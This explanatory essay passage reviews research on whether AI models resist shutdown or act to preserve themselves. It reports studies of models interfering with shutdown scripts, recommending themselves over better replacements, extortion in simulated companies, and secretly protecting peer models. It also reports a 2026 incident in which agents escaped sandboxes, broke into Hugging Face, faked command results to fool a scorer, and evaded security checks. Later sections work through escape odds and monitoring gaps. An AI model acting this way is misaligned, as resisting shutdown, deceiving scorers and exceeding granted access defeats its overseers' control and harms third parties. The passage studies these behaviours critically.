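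The last row of the table is the most relevant to Sutskever's phrase "above all else". A model with survival as a terminal goal would still have resisted after the maths, and none of the three models did. This is good evidence that they had no strong goal of that kind, or at least none that this test could reveal.

Results from threatening to wipe the model are weaker evidence, because a model that doesn't take the threat seriously has no reason to resist. When Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown was a trick or part of the real puzzle. This happened in 33% of failures without an advance instruction and in 89% of the much smaller number of failures with one. This suspicion could raise the measured resistance if the model treats getting around the shutdown as the solution, or lower it if the model concludes that nothing real is at stake.

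### What remains in dispute

Palisade had also tried clearer wording. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, it told models that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance mostly fell, but OpenAI's o3 still interfered at times, and Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%.

Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own test and found that it worked less well than the wording Google DeepMind had written. This counts against the claim that ambiguity was the whole problem, because Palisade's instruction doesn't look ambiguous. Google DeepMind sees the difference as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording, perhaps too sensitive. Its experiments did not include Grok 4, so they don't explain why that model resisted an explicit order almost every time.

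Palisade thinks the most likely cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. Some models may have learned to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully, though Palisade says this needs more work to confirm. Both groups think the models were mainly trying to finish the maths, but they disagree about how much of the fault lies in the prompt and how much in the training. A developer can quickly rewrite a prompt, but someone who has to stop an agent in an emergency may find that its prompt lacks the right instruction.

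A commenter on Google DeepMind's reply raised a different objection, that resisting shutdown to finish a task is just what the instrumental argument predicts, and that the clear instructions had merely outweighed that reasoning. A team member answered that the models had shown only a narrow version of the reasoning, in which shutdown would prevent one task the user had just set. The general version would be a tendency, learned in training, to stay on whenever possible. The commenter saw no real difference between the two, because a model that reasoned more would conclude that staying on helps with most tasks.

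The distinction still helps predict what current models will do. Narrow resistance should stop once the task is finished or the user abandons it, and the three models in Google DeepMind's test behaved this way. The experiment can't show whether more capable models, trained on much longer tasks, would develop general resistance.

### Judging the same replacement from both sides

A model could also favour itself in the advice it gives. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with another. They asked twice about each pair of systems, casting the model first as the system in use and then as the proposed replacement. The systems' test scores were the same both times, so a model judging by them should have given the same advice.

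In one scenario, the old system scored 75.7%, 60.7% and 80.6% on three standard tests, and the new one scored 84.4%, 61.6% and 85.8%, an average lead of about five points. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b played the old system, it advised the company to keep that system because the replacement might not fit in as well with existing safety and audit arrangements, though the prompt hadn't mentioned any. The same model recommended the change when it played the new system.

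The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model favours itself in both roles. A perfectly consistent model would score 0%. A model that chose at random would score 25%, since it would have a 50% chance of favouring itself in each role. The table below shows the four possible outcomes for three models.

| Model | Recommends the new system both times | Recommends the old system both times | Favours itself both times | Votes against itself both times |
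|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 41% | 3% | 55% | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 23% | 1% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 6% | 4% | 24% |

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models scored above 40%, and only 3 scored below 25%, the rate that coin tosses would produce. The highest rate was 78%, for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before it answers. More capable models were not reliably less biased. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 20% and its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 61%. The bias was worst when the new system was less than two points better, which made a biased choice easier to justify.

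Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preservation rate, but it voted against itself in nearly a quarter of the scenarios. When Migliarini and colleagues used real product names and published test results, it accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with lower scores. A low rate can therefore reflect excessive deference instead of good judgement.

### The neutral observer

A model may advise keeping a working system for unbiased reasons, since switching costs money and can go wrong. Migliarini and colleagues therefore also gave some of the models the same scenarios in the role of an outside evaluator with no stake in the result. In that role, the models often recommended the old system when the new one was only slightly better, but recommended the new one as its lead grew. For gpt-oss-20b, the outside evaluator's advice matched the advice it gave as the new system 81% of the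 time, and as the old system 51% of the time.

The researchers conclude that the inconsistency comes mostly from the old system resisting replacement rather than the new one overselling itself. But they designed the experiment so that the new system was better on average. A model that argued equally hard for either side would agree with a neutral judge more often in the role of the new system, because it would have the better case.

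This leaves role-play as a plausible explanation. The prompts tell the model that it is, for example, the company's payroll chatbot or coding assistant, and some require it to speak in the first person. It may then argue for the system as a lawyer would for a client. Researchers could test this by casting the model as a salesperson for each of the two products, or as an employee who might lose a job to a better-qualified applicant. If it changed its advice just as often in those roles, the experiment would have measured a habit of advocacy rather than self-preservation.

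### What lowered the bias

Migliarini and colleagues tested whether adding a sentence to the prompt would change the score. The table below shows the results for two versions of Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Instruct version answers immediately, while the Thinking version reasons before answering.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Instruct version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
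| None | 77% | 33% |
| A competitor will answer the same question | 81% | 39% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 68% | 17% |
| This is an evaluation | 79% | 20% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48% | 27% |
| You should accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

The Thinking version's score varied by about 15 points between repeated runs, so most of the differences in its column could be due to chance. The evidence that reasoning lowers the score is much clearer. The score for gpt-oss-20b fell from 70% at the lowest reasoning setting to 55% at the middle one and 38% at the highest. Turning reasoning off in a smaller Qwen model raised its score from 42% to 86%.

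More reasoning mostly made the models more consistent. If they had been pursuing survival as an ideal planner would, it should have made them better at doing so, or at least no worse. The extra reasoning may have given them more opportunity to notice the conflict of interest and correct for it. But they may also have noticed that they were being tested. The Thinking version scored lower when a prompt announced an evaluation, which gives some reason to suspect this.

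The result for a fine-tuned successor (the same model with some extra training) is consistent with Bostrom's point that an agent would care more about preserving its goals than about preserving a particular machine. Convenience could also explain it. An updated version of the current system would probably fit into a company's existing arrangements more easily than an unfamiliar one, so even an impartial adviser might recommend it more readily.

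The researchers also tried making the old system a known security risk, more likely than its replacement to produce malicious or vulnerable code. The bias persisted, rising in three of the six models tested and falling in the other three. In the trials with real product names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time, but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. It may have learned to favor its product line from marketing material, but the researchers can't tell whether training data or deliberate tuning was the cause.

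All of these results concern advice, which a manager is free to ignore. It is much less dangerous for a model to recommend itself than to stop the manager from switching it off.

### Threats of replacement and ordinary temptations

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models in higher-stakes scenarios set in fictional companies, in some of which the models faced replacement. According to the summary in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), models resorted to extortion and leaked information, and their behaviour changed when the experimenters varied whether the situation seemed to be a test.

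Later work suggests that the prompts caused much of this kind of behaviour. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes Google DeepMind research published in March 2026. In that research, scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Companies almost never stress this in real prompts, according to the research.

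Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed an experiment to resemble routine office work. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, the agent had to submit an analysis before the company decommissioned the machine it was working on. Other tasks involved overspent budgets or interrupted software updates, so the experiment measured rule-breaking to complete tasks in general, not just self-preservation. Each task had eight versions, and every model attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

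The models took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs each, so their true rates on these tasks are probably below about 2%.

The different versions help explain why the models took shortcuts. When the approved procedure was available and the shortcut was forbidden, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut would complete the task, the number rose to 37. Describing the task as critical made no difference, and adding language about the agent's existence didn't raise the rate. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it was useful and about 0.5% if it was useless.

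This pattern fits an agent trying to finish its work much better than one that fears being shut down. It also gives the instrumental argument limited support, since the models broke rules mainly when doing so helped them achieve a goal. In 74 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed as task-related shortcuts, the model had tried the approved route first.

A small follow-up tested the Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts. When the approved route was blocked, the models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. Like an employee, an agent may be less likely to cheat if it can report that a job is impossible.

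### Protecting other models

Some models also act to prevent another model's shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper from a team led by Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The team gave each one a job at a fictional AI company, such as grading another model's work or managing its files. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The team did not instruct the model to prevent the shutdown, but documents in the simulated workplace described its past dealings with the other model.

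All eight models sometimes protected their peer by interfering with the assessment or the shutdown. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Some models interfered when they seemed to be unobserved but not when their instructions suggested that people were watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly instead. It refused to do the work, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

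Models protected uncooperative peers too, though less often than friendly ones. This is hard to explain as a means to the assigned goal, because protecting the peer meant failing to do the job properly. Friendly peers might be useful for later tasks, which could explain why models protected them more often, but uncooperative peers offer no such benefit.

The models could still have preserved others as a means to some other goal, such as the survival of AI systems in general. But nobody gave them such a goal, and the experiment provides no independent evidence that they had one. The team considers several explanations, including role-play, patterns copied from training data, models applying their training to avoid harm too widely, and a real motive to preserve others. Song told Kahn that her team does not know which is right.

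Haiku's open refusal looks most like safety training applied too widely, since someone planning to save an ally would be unlikely to announce it. Anthropic also tells its Claude models that it will try to preserve the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) of retired versions. Kahn notes that this might teach Claude to treat deletion as serious, although it doesn't tell Claude to save other models. The secret interference by other models fits stories about loyal comrades at least as well as it fits a calculation about usefulness.

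The presence of a peer also made models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 1% of trials when alone and 31% when it knew of a peer. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang found the same effect in a separate experiment, where the rate rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake should resist shutdown even without a peer. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner", which suggests that the description of a relationship had changed the role it was playing.

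Song's team hasn't yet tested whether models would also protect a human employee facing dismissal. Researchers could also ask a model to delete something valuable that isn't an AI, such as the only copy of an archive. If models resisted those orders as often as orders to delete another AI, what looks like peer-preservation would be a wider reluctance to cause permanent loss.

### Lessons from research on apes

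In the 1970s, several research teams tried to teach human language to chimpanzees and other apes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares that work with current research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. The paper argues that the ape researchers read human traits into their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. It recommends that AI researchers avoid the same mistakes.

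The warning applies unevenly to the experiments on self-preservation. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials, so they can't fairly be accused of relying on anecdotes. But journalists describing these results rely heavily on vivid extracts from a model's reasoning, and a model can write that it wants to protect its partner without having anything like a human attachment. The complaint about theory is more serious. The term "self-preservation" has been applied to cases involving unfinished maths, biased advice about software and a refusal to delete somebody else's files, and one cause is unlikely to explain all three.

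The UK AI Security Institute points out that worrying behaviour is often compatible with a harmless explanation. For example, a model might delete important material because its instructions conflict or it misunderstood them.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of dangerous behaviour, rating whether each one measured what it claimed to measure and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious limitations. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The review covers models released up to the middle of 2025, and they selected studies partly for influence, which favours studies with striking results over those that found nothing.

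### Separating a survival motive from other causes

A test of motive needs conditions in which different motives would lead to different behaviour. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on investigating suspicious behaviour, recommends starting with a list of possible causes, including harmless ones such as confusion. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) warn that test scenarios can be artificial in many ways and say that removing the artificial features is worth the effort. The table below lists four possible causes of shutdown resistance and how a model would be expected to behave under each if an experimenter changed one feature of the test.

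| Cause of the resistance | The task is already finished | The prompt contains no dramatic details | An unrelated program faces shutdown instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival as a terminal goal | Resistance continues | Resistance continues | Resistance stops |
| Finishing the task | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Resistance stops |
| Playing a part | Depends on the part | Resistance weakens | May continue if the program is another AI |
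| Solving an apparent puzzle | Probably stops | Resistance weakens | May continue |

Researchers have tested some of these changes. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the task was finished first, and all three models tested complied. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues removed most of the dramatic details from their scenario, and resistance became rare. But no study has combined all three changes on the same models, and the models that resisted most in one experiment were often not tested in the others.

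The third column needs care with AI systems that have ties to the model, as the peer experiments showed. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, made a similar comparison in a very small model. The model chose between accepting and avoiding a shutdown, either its own or another program's, and Davaripour adjusted its internal activity to make it accept. The adjustment changed four answers in the final tests, all about the model's own shutdown. Four answers are far too few to show that the model has a special concern for itself, and Davaripour doesn't claim that they do.

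Finding no survival motive means little unless the test could have detected one. Researchers could check this by running the test on a model deliberately trained to value its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) takes a first step by training models on examples that argue against shutdown because it would lose accumulated knowledge and unfinished work, then testing them in 36 new scenarios. In one conversation, a model scored 8 out of 10 for arguing in favour of its own preservation, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone. A better check would use a model that still resisted shutdown when it had no knowledge or work to lose, because otherwise its behaviour resembles that of a model that only wants to finish its job.

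The hardest cause to rule out is that the models suspected they were being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Migliarini and colleagues tried to address this by suppressing the internal activity associated with noticing an evaluation. If the models had been hiding a bias because they knew about the test, the self-preservation rate should have risen, but it barely changed in one model and fell in another. The method works only to the extent that the researchers identified the right activity, and they couldn't use it on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose answers mentioned its conflict of interest unusually often.

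More realistic tests would give a model less reason to suspect that it is being tested. However, a fully realistic test of whether a capable model would resist shutdown would need a real shutdown and a real chance for the model to resist it. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to run such tests for the most dangerous behaviour, so laboratory evidence could remain limited even if the danger were real.

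## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 show self-preservation

In 2026 AI agents broke out of several tests that had nothing to do with survival. In each incident, the agents may have been trying to survive, to finish their task or to score well. The last two motives differ when an agent can get credit for work it hasn't done. Developers call taking such credit reward hacking, and an agent that does it is trying to score well rather than to finish the task.

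### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. In the test, an agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of part of the company's systems.

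OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had found one another on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model.

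Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. An agent given one of these programs could still try to get a passing score. Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could have submitted the right answers. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

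METR judged that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Its AI analysts classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most of these agents gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
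| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. Survival is not one of the categories. The third row is the closest match to the resource-gathering that Omohundro expected. Many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something useful there.

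OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as a by-product of the models trying to solve the tests. Like METR, it does not give survival as a motive, but "solve" is misleading because the agents had mostly given up on solving anything. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was finding out what it could do, fairly cautiously.

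### How the agents treated their own runs

Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. To learn how the scorer worked, or whether they could replace a program with an easier one, one of them had to run an experiment that might ruin its own task. In one case, the agent authorising the experiment told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer decided to go ahead. Another agent agreed to an experiment that its peers knew might crash it permanently, and its transcript ends right afterwards.

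The volunteers took account of what they were giving up. One tried to delay its experiment by two hours and wrote that its "gut" was against wasting its remaining budget, the amount of work it was still allowed to do. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen a flag in the forbidden way and so expected to fail. Before agreeing, one such agent wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." An agent that still expected to pass removed its experiment minutes before submitting its work, because the experiment might have made it fail.

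Agents would behave this way if they valued continuing to run only for the chance of a better score. An agent that valued survival for its own sake should have refused, however poor its chances of passing. But the volunteers had hundreds of copies, and Bostrom argued that a program with copies has little reason to protect any one of them. So their sacrifices don't show how they would have responded to a threat against every copy at once.

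Some of the agents' other behaviour resembles self-preservation but had a different purpose. Their sandboxes sometimes reset without warning, so they backed up their notes on the message board and built monitors to record each reset. But many of them were trying to cause resets, hoping to load an easier program or erase the record of their cheating, even though a reset would also have returned their own memory to an earlier state. The agent that founded the board was also preserving its work, rather than itself, when it gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget.

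The agents in the attack never received a shutdown warning like those in the laboratory experiments. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analyst had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks that some external process killed them, and it saw no discussion among the agents suggesting that they expected this. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, some noticed and either waited or told the others, although losing a stolen password is not much like being shut down.

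These transcripts still add to the laboratory results because they show agents choosing to risk their own runs in a situation that nobody had designed to test how much they valued them. But the situation was unusual, because OpenAI had disabled some safeguards, told the agents to hack and unintentionally given many of them tasks that nobody could complete.

### The dispute over hidden evidence

Yoshua Bengio has reportedly argued in TIME that the agents meant to hide evidence of what they had done. METR found a great deal of evidence for this. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent successfully faked the result of a command. The disagreement is about whom the agents wanted to deceive.

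In the cases METR saw, when agents explained why they wanted to alter a transcript, they wrote about fooling the automated scorer, not people. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. The agents also showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, even though it described the cheating openly and any human investigator would read it.

Other evidence supports Bengio's reading more strongly. Agents submitted malicious files to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions, and they often reasoned about how to avoid automated security checks. In searches of the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none did. One wrote that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. METR found only rare and weak signs of plans to deceive people, but it acknowledges that its search could have missed a more skilful forgery.

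Even clear proof that agents hid evidence from people would not show that they wanted to survive, because an agent that cheats to get a high score also has a reason to hide the cheating. Stronger evidence would be an agent that kept hiding its conduct after its score was no longer at risk, to avoid being switched off or retrained.

### Why the agents' reasoning is imperfect evidence

There are good reasons to take the agents' written reasoning seriously. METR (2025) had found that models which cheated in its tests knew that users didn't want them to. The agents in July were similarly candid. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. At least one doubted that anybody recorded its thoughts, so it had less reason to disguise them.

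But a model's reasoning may leave out part of what drives its behaviour. If training has rewarded a model for persisting, it may persist out of habit without writing down a reason. Many agents joined a project on the message board with very little deliberation. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations. This training might explain their helpfulness better than the altruism some of them expressed. The investigation did not cover how training had shaped the agents.

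The transcripts were also too long for three people to read in six days, so METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that a disguised submission to Hugging Face was malicious. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in the table carefully. A motive that agents rarely wrote down would also be missing from the table.

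The investigators could not rerun the test with a shutdown warning added, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure over the following days. That infrastructure would have been much more useful than Hugging Face's to an agent that wanted to survive, so the investigation left out the days when a survival motive might have been easiest to see.

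### Hard to stop without a wish to survive

The agents' behaviour began at least two months before the attack. OpenAI says that on 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. It kept looking for a way around the problem and tried to break into a software service that it shared with other agents. Four days later, another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and replied, and a message board developed.

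OpenAI missed chances to stop this. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' traffic then crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and restarted it with an empty copy, which erased the board. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board. OpenAI notes that the research model had been trained while the earlier board existed. The behaviour returned without anyone having to preserve the old messages or the agents that wrote them.

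An agent that pursues only a high score can be hard to stop. It may treat a security barrier as part of the problem it has to solve. It can leave notes and tools for other agents, so its work continues after its run ends. And if thousands of copies have the same training and similar impossible tasks, stopping one does not stop the rest.

However, the attack soon faded when the large group of agents stopped on 12 July, so switching the agents off worked. But OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. The incident is much better evidence that a company can lose track of its agents than that agents can defeat a determined attempt to shut them down.

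One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". It could be one even if no agent cared about surviving. Hugging Face had done nothing to the agents, and they broke in because they thought its systems held something useful. Their behavior resembles the indifference in Sutskever's highway comparison more than his claim about survival.

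Some agents did show restraint. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. But this was rare, and most agents that recognised an ethical problem carried on.

### Other incidents in 2026

Companies other than OpenAI have had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches involving its own models. METR had already pointed to other incidents at Anthropic in which, according to The Decoder, agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cybersecurity tests with live internet access, and other companies' agents have built improvised message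 boards too. These cases make it less likely that a peculiarity of one research model caused the July attack. But agents that escape to cheat are trying to get a better score, and an escape alone is not evidence that an agent wants to survive.

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra reflects how the company judged the risk and is weaker evidence about the model's motive. A company would have good reason to hold back a model that ignored its limits, whether the model did so to survive, to finish a task or to score well.

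METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers. The investigations would try to establish what motives caused the incidents and how training produced those motives. To test for self-preservation, investigators would need a working copy of the model so they could check whether it still resisted shutdown when being shut down wouldn't affect its score.

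## The capabilities the predictions assume, and what has been measured

Both of Sutskever's predictions are about AI that can do much more than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though arguments differ on how much more.

### How capable the AI has to be

Sutskever's survival claim requires AI at least as capable as the AGI he describes in *iHuman*, which does any human job better than a person, because his highway comparison assumes a very wide gap in power. In his dictatorship claim, he refers only to "AI" and doesn't specify how capable it must be.

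Forethought assumes only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people on every task at no greater cost, and considers superintelligence unimportant to its argument. It thinks AI well below human level in some areas might also be enough. But it doesn't claim that a regime could make itself permanent as soon as AGI existed, because developing AI with the right stabilising features could take longer.

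Amodei describes a more intelligent system, which he calls "powerful AI". Each copy works for days or weeks without help and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including giving people instructions. A developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

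The AI Amodei describes has no body, although it could control existing robots and help design better ones. A government could therefore have his "country of geniuses" and still need human soldiers, farm workers and electricians. Under Forethought's definition, AI can do those jobs too, for no more than a person would cost. Cost matters less for guards than for farm workers, because a ruler might pay much more for guards who never desert but couldn't feed a country for long with machines that cost more than the food they produced was worth.

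### What each prediction depends on

The table below breaks the two predictions into the abilities they assume.

| Prediction | Ability | Evidence by November 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable dictatorship | Reading communications at scale | Chinese platforms already scan private messages | Present systems |
| Durable dictatorship | Persuading citizens | AI out-persuaded human experts in a 2026 study | Present systems for one conversation; unknown for lasting belief |
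| Durable dictatorship | Replacing police and soldiers | Drones matter in battle but are not fully autonomous | Robots as well as software |
| Durable dictatorship | Running an economy without citizens' labour | Agents complete about a third of 4–8 hour research tasks at OpenAI | AGI and robots |
| Durable dictatorship | Staying loyal for decades | No direct test is possible yet; agents broke rules in 2026 | A solution to alignment that lasts |
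| Self-preservation | Knowing that shutdown is possible | Models read shutdown warnings and sometimes interfered | Present systems |
| Self-preservation | Planning over long periods | Models complete some software tasks that take a person 16 hours or more | Present systems for hours or days; perhaps AGI for years |
| Self-preservation | Copying itself | Models managed many of the separate steps in 2025 tests | Present systems for some steps; money and hardware for the rest |
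| Self-preservation | Running without human upkeep | Data centres still depend on people for power and repairs | AGI and robots |

Current systems are most clearly able to read messages and recognise a shutdown, though a model that can recognise a shutdown may have no tendency to avoid it.

### Persuading people and replacing them

The best measurement of persuasion is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

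This is good evidence that AI can persuade someone who is willing to listen. A dictator needs people to keep believing him through food shortages and lost wars, even though they know who controls the AI they are talking to. A single donation is weak evidence that AI could achieve this. But a ruler doesn't need to convince everybody, and an assistant that talked to citizens every day would have many more chances to persuade them than a canvasser gets.

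Software tests are much weaker evidence of whether AI could replace soldiers and police. Flying a drone into a target is easier than much of what police officers do, such as searching a flat or arresting someone without killing them. A regime might need far fewer men if drones did most of the killing, but it would still have to keep those men loyal.

The evidence about office work is better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% for those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

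OpenAI is a favourable place for such agents because its staff are experts in using them and much of its work is software. Even so, the company says that humans remain central to its research. If AI did a third of a country's office work, the workers could still stop that work by striking. They might do so more easily, because each would be supervising several agents.

Loyalty over decades is the hardest ability to measure, because agents of this kind have existed for only a few years. Forethought suggests testing AI in large numbers of simulated situations, including high-stakes ones. This could test decades' worth of decisions in weeks, but only in situations the testers had thought of. The evidence from 2026 gives a dictator reason to doubt AI's loyalty even over short periods. The agents in the July attack knew they had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, and they had been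 running for only days.

### Planning over long periods

An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off next month would have to form a plan and stick to it for weeks. The closest thing to a measurement of this ability is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt every task six times. It then fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

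*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

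A 50% chance of success may be enough for a programmer who can check the result and try again, but not for an agent that gets only one attempt. If *b* were 1 (an invented value) and the horizon were 16 hours, the model would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. If a secret escape took 20 steps and any mistake would alert the operators, an agent that got each step right 90% of the time would escape in about 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it would escape in about 82%. Its chances would be higher if the operators missed some mistakes, as OpenAI did for days in July. METR doesn't report horizons at 99% reliability, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

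METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that trend continued, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year in about two and a half years, because a working year is about 2,000 hours, roughly seven doublings from 16 hours. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, found that tasks barely got harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then got steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

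The number is also easy to overinterpret. METR compares models with people who are new to a project, such as freelancers, rather than with staff who know it well. Its tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can run unsupervised. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who have relied on horizons in their forecasts, write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite one would.

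METR updated its tests in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker at tasks that called for judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

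Poor judgement would handicap both an escaping agent and the "virtual Bismarck" that Amodei imagines advising a dictator. Their opponents react to what they do, so their problems have no fixed answer, and a strategist may not find out for years whether the advice was good. But an agent does not necessarily need to be good at long tasks to take part in a long project, as the shared message board in July showed.

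### Copying itself and staying on

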